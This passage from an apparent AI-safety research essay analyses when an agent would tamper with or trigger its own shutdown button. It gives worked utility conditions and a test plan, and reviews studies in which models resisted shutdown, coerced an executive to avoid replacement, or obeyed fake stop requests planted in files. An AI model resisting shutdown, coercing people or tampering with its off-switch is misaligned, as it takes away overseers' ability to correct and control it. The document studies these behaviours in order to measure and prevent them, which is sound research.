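Developers could also try asking for impatience. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models a list of choices between small sums sooner or later, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. They told the models to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" and estimated a discount factor from the answers. The estimates under the two instructions could differ by at most 0.33 (0.95 versus 0.62), and only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that difference. Some models gave the same answers under both instructions, and GPT-4o tended to shift in the opposite direction from the one requested.

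Precise instructions worked much better. When Fish and colleagues gave models the exact interest rate the user wanted, all 15 models tested this way made the right choice at least 94 per cent of the time. This shows that the models can calculate with a discount rate, but not that they would keep applying one to their own continued operation without being asked.

Deadlines are another way to limit what an agent cares about, and some models handle them badly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B, a small open model, $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and gave it a deadline of between one and five years. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time, but the model still chose the larger one about half the time, mainly because of the order of the options. Among 29 other models, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, got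 95 to 100 per cent of these choices right. The smaller Claude models used a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines. An agent that makes this mistake can't reliably care only about its current episode, even if it is trying to.

Designers may eventually be able to adjust a model's patience by changing its internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues located parts of Qwen3-4B that influence its choices about time and added a fixed pattern of numbers to the activity there. At the best setting, the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one rose by a factor of 3.4, and reversing the pattern shifted the model toward short-term answers. Making the pattern slightly stronger reduced the quality of the model's writing. They call the evidence suggestive, and it comes from a single small model, but the method would let a designer change patience without guessing how patient a training setting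 had made the model.

### Long tasks don't require a patient agent

Developers have strong reasons to want agents that can carry out long tasks, and this may seem to rule out impatience. The evaluation organisation METR tracks progress on long tasks with a "time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon does not measure how patient a model is.

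A model may take an hour to do a task that takes a person a week, so finishing it needn't involve much waiting. More importantly, a time horizon measures what an agent can do when given a task, whereas patience concerns what it would give up now for something later. An agent with δ = 0.999 might make too many errors to compile a catalogue of ten facts and still be willing to give up 999r to stay on. An agent with no patience could compile a catalogue of a thousand if an overseer approved each entry as the agent wrote it.

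The way developers train agents may still make the two rise together. If the fact-finder gets its whole reward when it delivers the finished catalogue, training will favour versions that keep working for a long time without reward. The longer the catalogue takes, the more patience the agent needs, and the more of its work a button press halfway through would waste. Rewarding each entry avoids that pressure, but someone must then be able to judge, before the catalogue is finished, which entries are worth having.

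## Testing a trained agent for the three premises

A trained agent will probably have some aversion to tampering, some sensitivity to the odds and some degree of patience, so a tester needs to know how these combine. For an agent that maximises expected utility, one condition is enough. The agent chooses Prevent over Leave when

(g − f)V > c + m.

V is the value of staying on, which is U − P after discounting. The value of the resources used in the attempt is c, and m is the strength of the aversion, both in the same units as V. The agent loses c and m whether or not the attempt works, so the probability of success affects only the left side.

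Suppose the fact-finder discovers 10 facts per step, and that the button is likely to be pressed at the next step but the fact-finder expects to continue indefinitely if it isn't. V is then 10δ/(1 − δ). Prevent lowers the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, takes time worth 40 facts and goes against an aversion worth 60 facts.

| Discount factor | V | (g − f)V | c + m | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
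| 0.9 | 90 | 36 | 100 | Leave |
| 0.99 | 990 | 396 | 100 | Prevent |

The switch happens at a discount factor of about 0.96. A developer who made the agent more patient so it could handle longer projects might therefore undo the protection without changing the aversion.

### How partial violations combine

We can include sensitivity to the odds by multiplying the left side by a number w between 0 and 1. The agent gives its influence on the button full weight at w = 1 and ignores that influence at w = 0. This is only a rough model, because an agent with w below 1 doesn't maximise expected utility.

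The size of these quantities matters more than whether the agent strictly breaks a premise. Any m above zero breaks Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, even if it is too small to matter. An agent with w = 0.01 still prefers a lower chance of a press, so it satisfies Better Chances, but it will seldom give up much to lower that chance. Similarly, a very impatient agent can satisfy Minimal Patience and still be unwilling to make the sacrifices that most tampering requires.

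Suppose a designer starts with the patient agent above, halves its sensitivity to the odds and triples its aversion. The agent now leaves the button alone, but any one of the changes in the last four rows is enough to make it manipulate the button again.

| Agent or situation | w(g − f)V | c + m | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.99, w = 1, c = 40, m = 60 | 396 | 100 | Prevent |
| w falls to 0.5 | 198 | 100 | Prevent |
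| w falls to 0.5 and m rises to 180 | 198 | 220 | Leave |
| …and the agent finds a method that costs only 5 | 198 | 185 | Prevent |
| …or a method it doesn't regard as tampering | 198 | 40 | Prevent |
| …or a method that lowers the chance of a press to zero | 248 | 220 | Prevent |
| …or its discount factor rises to 0.995 | 398 | 220 | Prevent |

The quantities on the left multiply, so a change in one can cancel a change in another. For example, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 slightly more than cancels the effect of cutting w to a tenth. The quantities on the right add up, so a strong aversion can make up for a low cost. But if a method is unfamiliar and has a low cost, both quantities may be small, and the agent needs only one such method.

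If w or V is exactly zero, the left side is zero however large the other quantities are. An agent that gains nothing by staying on is therefore much safer than one that gains a little, because patience or better odds can magnify a small gain.

### A test plan

A tester can't observe w, V or m directly, but can find the highest cost the agent will accept in order to tamper. By the condition above, this is

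c* = w(g − f)V − m.

Suppose an agent that survives a press can collect 200 facts, and the tester varies how far tampering lowers the chance of a press and how long the agent has to wait for the facts. The agent accepts costs up to these amounts:

| Wait for the payoff | Chance of a press falls by 0.4 | Chance falls by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 52 | 124 |
| 5 steps | 27.2 | 74.5 |

In the first row, doubling the effect on the button adds 72 to the accepted cost, so a reduction of 0.4 is worth 72 to the agent. It accepts only 52 for that reduction, and the difference of 20 is its aversion. In the second row, the same doubling adds about 47, because four extra steps of delay reduce the value to 0.656 of that in the first row. Since 0.656 is 0.9⁴, the agent's discount factor is 0.9.

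These figures can't separate w from V, because an agent that halves the odds and values the payoff twice as highly would give the same answers. The tester needs a comparison that doesn't involve the button. Suppose a storm might cut the agent's power, with the same odds and the same loss, and the agent can spend resources to protect the supply. The storm doesn't involve anyone's control over the agent, so an aversion to tampering shouldn't matter. If the agent would spend up to 72 to protect itself from the storm and up to 52 to prevent a press, the difference again gives its aversion. If doubling the effect raises that limit by 72 for the storm but only 36 for the button, the agent gives its influence on the button half the weight it gives other odds.

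| What the tester varies | Response of an agent that meets the premises | Response that points to a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the chance of a press | Accepted cost rises in proportion to the effect | Accepted cost barely changes: insensitivity to the odds |
| Delay of the payoff | Accepted cost falls slowly | Accepted cost falls steeply, or to zero after a fixed point: impatience |
| Type of tampering, with everything else fixed | Accepted cost matches the storm's for every type | Accepted cost is lower: an aversion, which is patchy if the gap varies by type |
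| Resource cost | Agent tampers until the cost outweighs the gain | Agent refuses even when tampering is free: an aversion, or no gain from staying on |

The tests of the odds should include methods of tampering that make a button press impossible and cases where a press is certain unless the agent tampers, since an agent that ignores other changes in the odds may still respond when a press becomes impossible or stops being certain. The tests of delay need at least three delays, since two can't distinguish discounting at a constant rate from hyperbolic discounting. If the agent refuses to tamper even when there is no penalty, the tester can offer a bonus for tampering, which is a negative penalty. The tests should also include some types of tampering that the developers left out of training.

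An agent may also give up no reward in any of the tests, for several possible reasons. To distinguish them, the tester can offer it a choice between a short life and a much better long one, with both outcomes certain. An agent that cares about staying on but ignores the odds will choose the long life. An agent with Thornley's preferential gaps will choose at random, even after the long life is made slightly better. A completely impatient agent also has no reason to prefer the long life if both begin the same way. The tester can identify this agent by its refusal to wait for a larger reward in a life of fixed length.

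A tester could first try the plan on simple agents with known values of w, δ and m. If the plan can't recover those values, it won't reveal much about a language model.

### Testing whether an agent causes a press

An agent that would rather be off has a negative V. It chooses Cause over Leave when

(h − g)(−V) > c + m,

where c and m now belong to Cause. These may differ from the values for Prevent. Training might, for instance, punish an agent for blocking its button and never give it a chance to press the button itself.

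The simplest test gives the agent bad prospects if it stays on. Suppose the fact-finder will lose 200 facts at the next step unless someone presses the button. At δ = 0.9, V is −180. Raising the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.9 increases its expected value by 72, so an agent with an aversion of 20 will give up as many as 52 facts to do it. The tester can then vary the odds, the delay, the number of facts given up and the type of tampering as before.

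The tester should also include a case where U and P are equal. If the agent reliably chooses Prevent or Cause in that case, this suggests that it likes tampering for its own sake. Another case should give the agent a chance to rig its button to go off only when an archive turns out to be poor.

A tester has to distinguish such attempts from justified shutdown. The agent should have good reason to believe that a button press is not evidence about whether its work is harmful, for example because the presses follow a random schedule. Otherwise, an agent that seeks shutdown might be trying to avoid doing harm.

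### What the maths-problem experiments isolate

No published experiment follows a plan like this, but several have measured whether language models resist shutdown. In the experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, where asking for the next maths problem would trigger a shutdown, the wording of the instructions often made a large difference to resistance. But Thorstad reports that Grok 4's resistance fell only from 72 to 67 per cent when the instructions added that it should comply even if this interfered with its current task.

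In the experiment, shutdown was certain unless the model intervened, and intervening took little effort. The experiment therefore tested only one change in the odds of shutdown, one level of effort and one delay. It can't show how a model would respond to a smaller change in the odds or a more distant payoff.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, examined why models resist in this setting. Both worked at Google DeepMind, and they began with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version of the experiment about a thousand times. They counted any response other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, even if it did not interfere with the shutdown.

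| What the model knew | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| It had problems to solve, and a shutdown notice arrived partway through | 7% |
| A notice might arrive, and it should comply | 84% |
| Shutdown had priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| It should shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

The priority instruction also told the model to keep requesting the next problem. Without that line, the model had sometimes done nothing, apparently because it treated doing nothing as the way to accept shutdown. With the same clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs. Zero failures in 1,000 runs rules out a failure rate much above 0.3 per cent in that setting, but not in others. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work generally, and they found that Schlatter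 and colleagues' clarified prompts worked less well than their own.

They conclude that conflicting instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive, which seems right for this experiment. The last row of the table is particularly useful because it covers the case where no task is left to finish. V should then be close to zero unless the model values running for its own sake, and the models complied.

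But Thornley's theorems don't require the agent to have a drive to survive. An agent that wants to stay on only to finish its maths problems still prefers U to P. In the discussion below the post, one author distinguishes this narrow resistance, which depends on the task at hand, from a general tendency towards self-preservation. A critic replies that an agent given a different task each time could work out that staying on would help with each one, and so resist shutdown just as widely. The author answers that developers could give such an agent constraints that take priority over its task, while an agent with a lasting goal of its own might ignore them.

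This disagreement matters for how designers should respond, but either kind of resistance makes V positive. We also can't tell from the success of the clearer instructions which quantity they changed. They may have lowered V, because finishing the problems no longer counted as the goal, or raised m, because resisting now meant disobeying a clear order. A test could vary the value of the remaining work while keeping the instructions fixed. Raising that value would make no difference if the instructions had removed V, but raising it enough might bring the resistance back if they had raised m.

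An experiment by Anthropic, cited by a commenter on the post, gives some reason not to dismiss self-preservation altogether. Most of the models tried to coerce a company executive who planned to replace them, even when they had no explicit goal and the replacement had the same priorities. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire to survive, bad reasoning or suspicion about the set-up.

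### Requests to stop during ordinary work

*ShutdownMod*, whose authors include Thornley, covers a much wider range of situations. The researchers took recordings of agents fixing software bugs and carrying out command-line tasks, and of developers working with a coding assistant. They cut each recording at about ten points, inserted a request to stop and observed how a model responded. The six kinds of request included a plain order to stop, a notice that the task had been cancelled and a warning that the budget was almost used up. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

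The researchers planned 63,000 tests of seven models. For the command-line tasks, they also tried the requests without a signature, and planted fake requests, which a model should ignore, in files that the models read while working.

| Model | Bug fixes | Command-line tasks | Developer sessions | Command-line tasks, no signature | Fake requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
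| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The percentages are rates of non-compliance, and in some of the remaining responses the model neither stopped nor continued the work. On the command-line tasks, Fable 5 had no non-compliant responses but stopped only 94 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek stopped 72 per cent of the time. The measure can make a model look worse than it is. In the developer sessions, models agreed to stop but chose "postpone" in about a fifth of the non-compliant responses whose reasons the researchers could classify.

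Doubt about who sent the request seems to explain much of the resistance. When Fable 5 could check a signature, its non-compliance on the command-line tasks fell from 23 per cent to none. The comparison is imperfect because the version with signatures also told models exactly how to register a decision to stop. Some models refused or postponed even after a successful check, often to finish their work. In the developer sessions, this happened in about 0.8 per cent of all responses.

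Notices that the task had been cancelled produced the least non-compliance in all three settings, between 0.3 and 1.1 per cent. This fits the condition about the value of staying on, because finishing cancelled work gains the model little. But the requests differed in several other ways, so the researchers can't attribute the result to value alone.

The other result concerns timing. If a model gets most of its reward when it finishes a task, discounting should make it more likely to continue as the end approaches. On the bug fixes, non-compliance did rise, from 0.3 per cent near the start of the recordings to 1.2 per cent near the end, and models more often wrote that they were nearly finished. But on the command-line tasks non-compliance was lowest at the end, and in the developer sessions it hardly changed. The position of a request also doesn't measure how much work remains, so these results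 can't serve as a test of patience.

The fake requests come closest to testing whether an agent is too ready to shut down. A shutdown-seeking agent might well comply with them, but so might an agent that is merely obedient and easy to fool. A better test would let the agent give something up to cause a button press when nobody had asked it to stop.

*ShutdownMod* doesn't isolate any of the three premises, and doesn't claim to. The paper notes that it tests whether a model complies with a shutdown request that has already arrived, so a model that had persuaded its operator never to send one would score perfectly. It suggests putting the shutdown mechanism inside the environment, where a model could interfere with it. Researchers could then also vary the odds and the sacrifice involved. The paper tested only goals that the models were given during the task, so its results may not apply to a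 model that acquired a goal of its own during training.

### When a model recognises the test

Thornley's lotteries depend on what the agent believes, and a model may not believe what a tester tells it. If it thinks the shutdown is staged, it may expect to lose nothing when the button is pressed and to gain nothing real by preventing the press. The tester's calculations will then use the wrong values of f, g and V.

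Rajamanoharan and Nanda found signs of this in Gemini's reasoning. Without a warning, the model wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge in a third of the runs where it failed to comply. With the warning, it failed less often, but it wondered about this in 89 per cent of those failures. One of them compares the model to someone in an escape room who hears that picking up the key will end the game. That person might reasonably treat the announcement as another puzzle.

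Detecting a test can therefore make a model look more resistant than it is. It can also make the model look less resistant than it is, if the model has learned that the testers want it to comply. A tester can't correct for this without knowing which effect is stronger.

*ShutdownMod* tried to measure how obvious its tests were by asking two other language models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The developer sessions averaged 0.43 without the shutdown exchange and 0.79 with it, while the other two kinds of task scored above 0.9 either way. Recordings of real work, such as the developer sessions, therefore make better test material, although adding the shutdown request removes much of the advantage. The judging models also gave high estimates to genuine transcripts from a separate collection, which averaged 0.81. Their estimates don't establish whether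 the tested models believed they were being evaluated.

After the model has chosen, the tester can ask it how likely it thought a button press was with and without tampering. If its answers don't match the odds in the test, the tester shouldn't use the result to estimate how sensitive the model is to those odds. A model might not report its beliefs accurately, so this check can catch some mistakes but can't prove that a test worked.

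### Whether models have preferences to measure

The test plan assumes that a model has fairly stable values of w, V and m. Thornley's theorems require a model's choices to form a consistent pattern, even if the model doesn't really want anything. The evidence that models choose this consistently is mixed.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries. A ranking fitted to some of a model's answers predicted its other answers with 94 per cent accuracy on average. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Other models compared the pieces without knowing which outcome was at stake.

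| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome rather than a low-ranked one | 51% |
| An explicit appeal for effort rather than none | 77% |
| A harmful outcome rather than none | 41% |

The models wrote better when asked to, but not when doing so would bring about outcomes they had said they preferred. So a model might say it would rather keep running but give up nothing to do so, or say it doesn't mind being shut down but still resist. This is a good reason to measure V by what an agent gives up, as the plan does, instead of by asking it.

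The result doesn't show that the theorems fail to apply to these models. The theorems concern choices between actions, and a model might choose the outcome it prefers when given the option, yet not write a better essay to get it. The models may also have doubted that any sponsor existed. They also wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, so the consequences described in a prompt can affect what they do.

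Studies of actual choices aren't fully reassuring either. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which examines the tasks models choose, cites work by Yamin and colleagues that found such choices only moderately coherent. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested time preferences by presenting the same choice in eight contexts. The share of long-term choices changed by more than 20 percentage points for some models and barely changed for others. A tester who used only one context could mistake the effect of that context for patience.

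The method of questioning can also affect the results. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compared six models' judgements of single items with their choices between pairs of offers, and found that the two persistently disagreed. The models were judging what a user would want, so this isn't direct evidence about their own preferences. But it suggests that a tester should offer a model a series of choices that require giving up different amounts, rather than ask it to name the most it would give up. It would also help to reverse the order of the options and repeat the choices in several contexts.

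Repeating the same choice is also the only way to interpret a low rate of resistance. A model that resists in 4 per cent of tests might resist 4 per cent of the time in every situation, or every time in 4 per cent of situations. In the first case, it doesn't reliably choose Prevent anywhere, so the First Theorem's conclusion is false of it. In the second, it may behave exactly as the theorem predicts in the situations where it has most to gain. *ShutdownMod* mostly recorded one response to each request at each point, so its rates can't distinguish the two cases. If a tester repeated each request 50 times at the same point, the first model would resist about twice at every point, and the second would resist all 50 times at a few points and never at the others.
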